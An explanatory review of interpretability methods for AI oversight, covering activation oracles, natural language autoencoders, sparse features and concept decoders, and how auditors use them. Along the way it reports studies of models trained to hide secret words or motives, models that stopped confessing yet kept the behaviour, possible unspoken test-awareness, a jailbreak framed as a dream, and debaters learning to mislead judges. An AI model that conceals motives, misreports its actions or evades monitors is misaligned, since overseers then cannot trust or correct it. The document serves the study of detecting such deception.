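In two other tasks, the explainer predicted the effect of an experiment on the subject. One experiment replaced a vector inside the subject with a vector from another sentence. The other removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0% of the vector experiments, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted them in 54.1%. For the hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5.0% and 8.9%, so a model doesn't make good use of whatever access it has to its own internals by default. The difference may be large for hints because a copy of the subject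 can work out what answer it would give without the hint, while another model has to guess.

Other studies disagree about whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no such advantage. After training on data about themselves and about each other, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

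The strongest recent result in favour comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). Its researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the model had done or would do. The observer uses the same weights and sees the whole conversation, so no one has to choose a few vectors to insert. On five new tests for problems such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the average AUROC was:

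| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer in the same model | 0.907 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |
| Other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer did much better than other models with the same training data. But a different model that only read the transcript, without this training, also beat those models, so lack of access to Qwen's internals can't be their only problem. The table also shows that activation oracles did slightly worse than a monitor that reads ordinary text.

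### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested Claude models that had not been specially trained to report on their activations. He told the models that he might inject a "thought", then injected concepts into their activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

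This design largely prevents the model from guessing the concept from context, because Lindsey used the same prompt whichever concept he injected. He also required the model to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own output.

Naming the injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" vector late in a model can make it write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything unusual. In the open model Gemma3-27B, detecting and naming depend on largely different mechanisms in different layers. Training also seems to partly hide the model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from zero to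 7.3%.

An activation oracle needs to name what a vector contains, so the 20% figure isn't a limit on how well oracles can work. Lindsey's vectors were also much simpler than the ones an oracle usually reads, since each stood for one concept and he could choose its strength. The experiments show that a report can be partly right. Opus 4.1 detected high-strength random vectors in 9 of 100 trials and named things such as "mirror" and "water" with no clear pattern. It may have been right that something had changed but made up what it was.

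### Oracles that stop reporting a concept

One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a fine-tuned model if it trains on that model's activations. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. They then compared three kinds of oracle on the copies that gave hints most freely:

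| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became bad specifically at reporting "leaf". When Bersia and Gaintseva made a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The "moon" oracle did the reverse.

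A linear probe could still identify the hidden word from an oracle's own activations far more often than chance, but the oracle didn't give it as an answer. Undoing the training changes in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, which suggests that the problem arises in those layers. The oracle probably learns to ignore the word's trace because it is present throughout training but is almost never part of the right answer.

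The experiment covers one model and five words, and the effect was weaker in models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. But *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports a similar problem with behaviour. Oracles trained from models that already had an unusual habit rarely identified that habit.

The safest approach for auditors is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the unwanted behaviour appeared, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their tests. But with a real model, auditors may not know when the behaviour appeared, and some behaviours emerge during pretraining, before a usable clean version exists.

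## Can a description be checked by rebuilding the activation from it?

Researchers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct answers for most of what an activation vector contains. Another way to test a description is to give it to a second model that rebuilds the vector from the words alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain a lot of information about the original.

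In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a training method based on this test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe vectors and another to rebuild the vectors from the descriptions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a short English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

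### From a vector to text and back

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector in its prompt, as an activation oracle does. An oracle answers a particular question, which may suggest an answer, but the verbalizer is always asked for a description. It responds with a few short passages.

The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It reads the description but not the original text. A learned linear adjustment then turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token of the prompt into a guess at the original vector.

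Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every vector to a length of 1, so the loss depends only on direction. If h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

They report the results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

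FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the loss is 0.06 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.20, the FVE is 0.70.

### How the verbalizer learns to write

A plain copy of the subject model has never been given a vector from a middle layer in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use there to predict the next word. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned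 to produce the vectors from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the subject model represents. The next stage, reinforcement learning, doesn't use these summaries. For each vector, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each one. If the errors are 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time to match the original vectors. The FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

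The loss doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start helps prevent this, although writing quality still declines during training.

### Whether the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of what the vectors should contain. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The missing information may be absent from the vector or hard to put into words, or the test may be too noisy to show a larger gain. The researchers also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests are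 useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that anyone needs one.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that the subject model can't report from the text. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and had the model read blog posts, old books and English essays. Qwen then had to name the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, once from the text and once from the NLA's descriptions of a few vectors. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question phrasings. This is better evidence than a test that the model can solve from the text alone, although the verbalizer may have inferred some of the answers itself from a rough impression of the text.

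More training didn't always help. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved steeply over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Between steps 100 and 500, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at naming the period of a book and the technique behind the answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

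### Hidden codes and copied text

Since the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry meanings a reader wouldn't guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Rewriting would destroy a code that depended on exact wording or order. The results show little sign of such a code in these NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

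The verbalizer could also help the reconstructor by quoting the original text. Descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, but they can't reproduce a long document because they have fewer than 500 tokens. Quoting just the last few words may still be enough for a respectable score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that could read the vectors of 12 neighbouring tokens reached about 0.8. These figures are for Qwen3-8B and may differ for Claude.

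### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If a description identifies something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 writes a next line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the vector at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests the model has planned the rhyme.

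The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two rebuilt vectors, Δ. While the model processed the line break, they scaled Δ to α times the length of the model's own vector and added it to that vector.

At α = 0.5 and above, the line no longer ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the model's vector outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer in which earlier work had located the plan.

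The steering shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that affects the model. But adding that direction might make the model mention mice more often whether or not it had planned to mention a rabbit.

A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told the model that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd". But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

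Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited vector influenced the choice of number. But they argue that the model could have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, so the experiment doesn't show that the original vector contained a belief about rewards. The vector could instead have contained a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

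### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain specific false statements. The description of the couplet quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives another example from the same description, the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims about the text and judge whether each was true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or details, and most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

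The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. This is surprising because false claims contribute less to reconstruction, so training should favour true ones. When the researchers deleted one claim at a time, the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for related false claims than for unrelated ones. But the pattern is too noisy to tell whether any particular claim is true. Šekrst and Geld think it reflects closeness more than truth. Naming the wrong dynasty would bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original than mentioning a recipe would, so the wrong dynasty would count as partly useful.

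Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing in several descriptions were more often true. They therefore read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and look for other evidence before relying on what the descriptions say.

All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model is planning to deceive someone can't be checked that way, and nobody has measured how often such claims are false.

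### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites their main result as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't ensure plausible descriptions.

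First, they ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the descriptions in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions have limited space, and a sentence that is the same for every vector doesn't help to rebuild any of them. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions still contained the theme after 200 steps. So training can remove a bias that doesn't help with reconstruction.

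Then they asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false, and compared the result with an ordinary NLA.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made true claims rarer even in the ordinary NLA.

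One likely explanation is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few true words. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. The ordinary descriptions also end with a passage about the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes this format for the open NLAs that Anthropic released. An NLA trained on only the last passage of each summary still reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also help the reconstructor if they vary with the text in a regular way. For example, if the verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection.

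This experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Larger NLAs are more accurate. The same researchers estimated that 64% of the claims about themes from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But that NLA has an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of theirs, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more truthful descriptions.

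### Why a false sentence can pass the test

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a description. Suppose that a verbalizer V writes "Spanish" wherever it should write "Russian", and the other way round. The reconstructor R reverses the swap before it rebuilds the vector. If σ stands for the swap, the two changes cancel:

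(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The swap leaves the rebuilt vectors and the FVE unchanged, but anyone reading the descriptions would mistake Russian speakers for Spanish speakers every time. The same is true of any consistent exchange of meanings. A real NLA is unlikely to do this because the warm start teaches both models the ordinary meanings of words, but a high FVE is no further evidence that the meanings haven't been exchanged.

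A description can also mislead without any such code. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims, that a vector is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the first claim alone. The score would then be the same whether the second claim was true, false or missing. They call this the difference between identifying a state and explaining what it does.

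In experiments too, a description can identify its vector and still get facts wrong. In Chalnev's version of the method, the vector rebuilt from a description was closer to the correct original than to any of 999 others in 95.7% of cases. But for a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Denamganaï measured the gap with released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims. Another language model then had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description of one vector from near the end of the conversation. Some accounts can be ruled out without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from an unrelated conversation and calculated

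gain = (score with the right description − score with an unrelated one) / (1 − score with an unrelated one)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%, and for Gemma the gain was about 25%. A model that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, the score for Qwen was 0.857, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

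This may not all be due to the verbalizer, because a single vector may lack many details of a conversation. A linear probe trained on the vectors also gained only 17% at best. In a second test, though, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The vector contained information about whether the hint had caused the answer, since a linear probe could detect it, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

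### What the missing variance may contain

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may come from information in the description that the reconstructor fails to use, and some from detail that doesn't fit into a few hundred words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may contain information it can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

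A small part of a vector can have a large effect on behaviour, so the size of the missing part is a poor guide to its importance. If the signal for whether to refuse a request makes up 0.5% of the variance, a description that leaves it out would lower the FVE by only about 0.005, say from 0.700 to 0.695. Training therefore does little to make the verbalizer mention the signal if it could use the same words to describe something that accounts for more of the variance. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that this is why their descriptions lost information about mathematical techniques and historical periods as training went on.

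Chalnev found that descriptions can leave out information that is in the vectors. When Qwen3-8B read simple arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe could find the first digit of the answer in its vectors every time, but the descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time.

Other information may be in a different layer. On six models trained to hide a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA named the word more reliably from early-layer vectors than from vectors at the layer it was trained on. Giving the verbalizer vectors from 28 layers at once helped with these models. It may not help in general, because the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, and training rewards the verbalizer only for mentioning information that helps rebuild that layer.

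### Rewarding true claims

A more direct remedy for confabulation is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the text and several possible continuations. Claims that were specific and true raised the reward, and false claims lowered it.

When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned a club at Loyola Chicago, while the new one mentioned a "likely university setting", which is vaguer and so harder to get wrong. When they used the reward for only the last 50 steps, the claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the descriptions became worse at revealing concepts that the researchers had injected.

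However, the judge can check only what the text says and how it might continue. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so this method doesn't directly make them more reliable.

### Descriptions as leads

An unreliable description can still be useful if it suggests something researchers can check another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

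In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic. The layer mattered here too, since NLAs from a later layer didn't mention the motive.

An auditor may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also had the NLAs describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's vectors and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one.

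Auditors can't practically use an NLA to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each vector. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the vectors of neighbouring tokens to save time. This helped detect made-up information that ran over several tokens, but it weakened signals that were strong at only one token, such as a secret word.

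Leads are hardest to check when they concern what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that this method counted 26% of transcripts from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. If the mentions were independent, a test would need to come up in only about 0.6% of descriptions to produce the 26% figure, so that figure depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample.

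Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test also raised the measure, and making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower it. That is good evidence that the descriptions track some real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference needn't be a belief, because a vector that encoded only the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way under all these conditions.

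## What should be passed to an explainer: neurons, features or whole vectors?

A model that explains or monitors another model can be shown its activations in units of different sizes. Each neuron can have a description that people can check, but there are far too many neurons to read at every token. A whole activation vector takes up almost no room in the explainer's input, but nobody can see which part of it led to the explainer's answer. SAE features and small learned sets of concepts fall between these extremes.

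### The size of the input

Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons has a positive or negative activation at every token, so a full account of one token needs one description per neuron. At 20 tokens per description, that is about 9.2 million tokens, roughly 70 times what fits in the model's context window. The real figure would be higher, because the explainer that Choi and colleagues used averaged about 26 tokens per description (595 million tokens for about 23 million descriptions), and the activation values would add more.

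| Input | Length | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of all neurons, one token of text | 9.2 million tokens | About $21,000 to write and score the descriptions |
| Descriptions of the 257 neurons traced for the Dallas question | 5,140 tokens | The same descriptions, plus a new trace for each question |
| Descriptions of 60 SAE features, one token and one layer | 1,200 tokens | Training an SAE and describing its features |
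| Descriptions of 16 learned concepts, one token and one layer | 320 tokens | Training the concepts and the explainer together, then describing the concepts |
| Raw vector of 4,096 numbers, one token and one layer | One embedding | Training an oracle, about 10 hours on one processor for an 8B model |

An embedding takes up as much space in a prompt as one token. For a 1,000-token text, the vectors from one layer would take up the space of 1,000 tokens, while the SAE descriptions would take up 1.2 million tokens and the neuron descriptions 9.2 billion.

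There are too many neuron descriptions to pass them all to an explainer, so some have to be selected first. One way to select them is circuit tracing, which works backwards from a particular output, such as "Austin", to find the neurons that contributed to it. This would leave out a neuron that represented something important but had no effect on that output. That matters for oversight because an auditor may be looking for something the model isn't currently acting on.

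### Neuron descriptions in use

Transluce built its neuron descriptions into an observability interface, where people can chat with Llama, see which neurons are active and turn groups of them up or down. An AI assistant searches the descriptions for neurons relevant to the user's query and sorts them into clusters. One early user asked how many r's are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. The user found clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

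Choi and colleagues drew two lessons from pilot experiments with the interface. First, descriptions need to be precise, because someone who suppresses a neuron needs to know which related texts do not activate it. Simulation scores are a poor guide to this. Second, people need help even with good descriptions, because there are too many to read. Clustering helps somewhat, but the assistant sometimes failed to find informative clusters, so Choi and colleagues suggest letting users guide it towards the concepts they care about.

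The experiments also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues raise the possibility that superposition causes these misfirings, in which case seeing them could help explain the model's errors. But an explainer given only the descriptions would wrongly explain the activity as related to the Bible. Even if only one neuron in 10,000 is active on text that doesn't fit its description, the explainer receives about 46 misleading descriptions per token.

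Selecting the most important neurons doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer can have activations below the range covered by their top exemplars, and their descriptions may not hold at those lower activations.

Neurons are easier to check because researchers can test each one's description and effect separately. An explainer that works from neuron descriptions mainly loses what the attention blocks contribute and anything missing from the descriptions.

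### Searching through SAE features

A list of active SAE features is much shorter, but it can only contain concepts in the SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met this limit when they audited the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, whose hidden motive was to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One of these supposed biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others. An auditing agent could therefore find individual habits in the feature list but miss their common cause.

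The researchers trained this SAE on general text. In earlier work, an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model helped an auditor find the cause. The best SAE for an audit may therefore need training data that the auditor doesn't have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of input on the same task. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator agent could chat with a model and use additional tools, then submit up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

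With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. Activation oracles were the best of the tools that used the model's internals. On one group of models, they beat chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours, and for opposition to AI regulation they raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. SAE features helped less. Groups of features such as "regulatory frameworks" sometimes pointed directly to the answer, but the agent had to pick them out of a long list without knowing what to look for.

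The best tools overall had another model write many varied prompts, ran them through the suspect model and gave the agent all the responses, without using any internals. Two tools of this kind succeeded more than 50% of the time. However, these hidden behaviours show up in what the models write, so the result is weaker evidence about a problem that hasn't yet affected a model's output.

Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested separately barely helped the agent. It often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, and it sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as its target. The form of the input therefore matters as well as its content, because a list that contains the answer is of little use if the explainer can't tell which entry it is.

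### Sixteen concepts per token

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer together with the units it reads. An encoder reduces each activation vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. Like an activation oracle, the decoder is a copy of the subject model with an adapter. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

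For an activation vector a, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc and the offsets b give a score to each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb then turns the result into a vector that the decoder can take in place of a word. For example, if TopK kept two of five scores, it would turn 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9 into 0, 3.1, 0, 1.7 and 0.

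This channel carries less than 1% as many bits as the original vector. The vector takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying which 16 concepts are active takes about 196 bits, and giving their strengths takes another 256.

The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on web text, cut into passages of three 16-token pieces. Llama processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder predicted the third. Without a correction, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use during a run of 72 million tokens. Nudging unused concepts towards vectors that had almost activated them kept over 90% in use. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as whether they are married.

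The researchers left age and gender out of this second stage to use as a test. After enough training on web text, the decoder answered questions on both about as well as LatentQA, which receives the whole vector. The decoder did poorly with an ordinary SAE as the encoder. Sixteen concepts can therefore carry this kind of information, but it helps to train the explainer and the concepts together.

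Harder tasks showed more of what the concepts leave out. In one, the researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. When the trick was a complicated storytelling game, compression lost information that the decoder could have used. Giving it the whole vector more than tripled its success rate, even though it had trained only on compressed ones.

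In another task, Llama had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder often revealed the real shortcut, though it again worked best when given the whole vector. In both tasks, the important fact was in the prompt, so text inversion could explain these results.

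That objection doesn't apply to the last task, in which the researchers injected one of 58 concepts while Llama processed the message "Hi." The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did.

### Tracing an answer back to its concepts

The main benefit of the narrow channel is that people can see everything the decoder received. Huang and colleagues used this to examine a surprising answer. Llama usually says that it refuses harmful requests to protect the user, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

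This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests. The decoder's answer depends on the active concepts, so it isn't independent of the description, even though a separate process produced the description.

A second case has better support. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons, and concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. In an earlier experiment at Transluce, suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, which supports both the decoder's answers and the concept descriptions.

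The concepts that help a decoder aren't always clear to people. In one example, Llama assumed that the user was a man, and the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". In a comparison of dictionaries on the injected concepts, SAE features had directly relevant descriptions more often than the decoder's concepts did. The descriptions of the decoder's concepts also stopped improving much after about 100 million tokens of training, and those of SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

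*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, argues that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. On this view, the concepts need only be a summary that the decoder can use and a person can check, even if they aren't the model's true parts. Steinhardt suggests replacing the plain list of concepts with something more structured, such as logical statements, because a list of "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom.

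### The whole vector

Passing the raw vector keeps the most information from the chosen layer and token, and it needs no dictionary or descriptions. But as *Activation Oracles* acknowledges, the oracle doesn't show how it got its answer from the vector. Researchers can ask again, change the vector or test the answer on the subject model, but they can't look up the concept that led to it.

Oracles also do better with more vectors. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the vector from the last token and 2.10 with vectors from the last 50 tokens. The second score is still low, but it was higher than Qwen's own score when asked with the full text. Vectors from five layers for 50 tokens make 250 embeddings, about as long as a page of text, while describing every neuron for those tokens would take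 459 million tokens.

An explainer with more context can draw conclusions that the subject model never reached, which is a reason to give it less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer with only one vector has less opportunity to do this. If so, adding vectors could make an explainer more accurate about the situation but make it harder to tell what the subject model had concluded.

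The explainer may also draw on what it already knows. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers in a test on topics that Chinese models censor. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. One oracle, when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

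These weaknesses matter less if the vector's description is only used to form a hypothesis, which can then be checked with smaller units. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers traced the influence of individual SAE features and found that one for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool's reply, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

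### The means to report a problem, but no reason to

Access to a model's internals can help an explainer find problems, but doesn't give it an incentive to report them. Critics have raised this objection to debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue before a judge, and to letting the debaters inspect each other's activations. Training rewards a debater for winning, so it will learn to mislead the judge if that wins more often than exposing deception. Relying on an explainer therefore requires assuming that it will do its best to expose deception, which is much the same assumption one was unwilling to make about the model being explained.

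A model's reports about its behaviour can quite easily be inaccurate. Some models in *AuditBench* learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents, and at first they admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts. After the most effective training against confessing, they admitted to it on about 2% but still behaved the same way. Oracles, verbalizers and concept decoders usually start as copies of the subject model, so they might inherit a tendency to misreport.

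Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the subject model would not, because it is rewarded for describing the vector as fully as possible. But that reward gives little weight to a small signal in the vector, even if that signal indicates something dangerous.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training explainers on tasks whose results researchers can check, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that turn a behaviour off. An explainer then loses reward when an experiment shows that its answer is false. Steinhardt would also reward explainers for making claims that people can test. Such training rewards accuracy about whatever gets checked. Nobody can directly check whether a model intends to deceive, so honesty on that question would have to carry over from questions that can be checked. The concept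 decoder's training on questions about users did carry over to questions about secret hints, but nothing in that training had rewarded it for hiding a hint.

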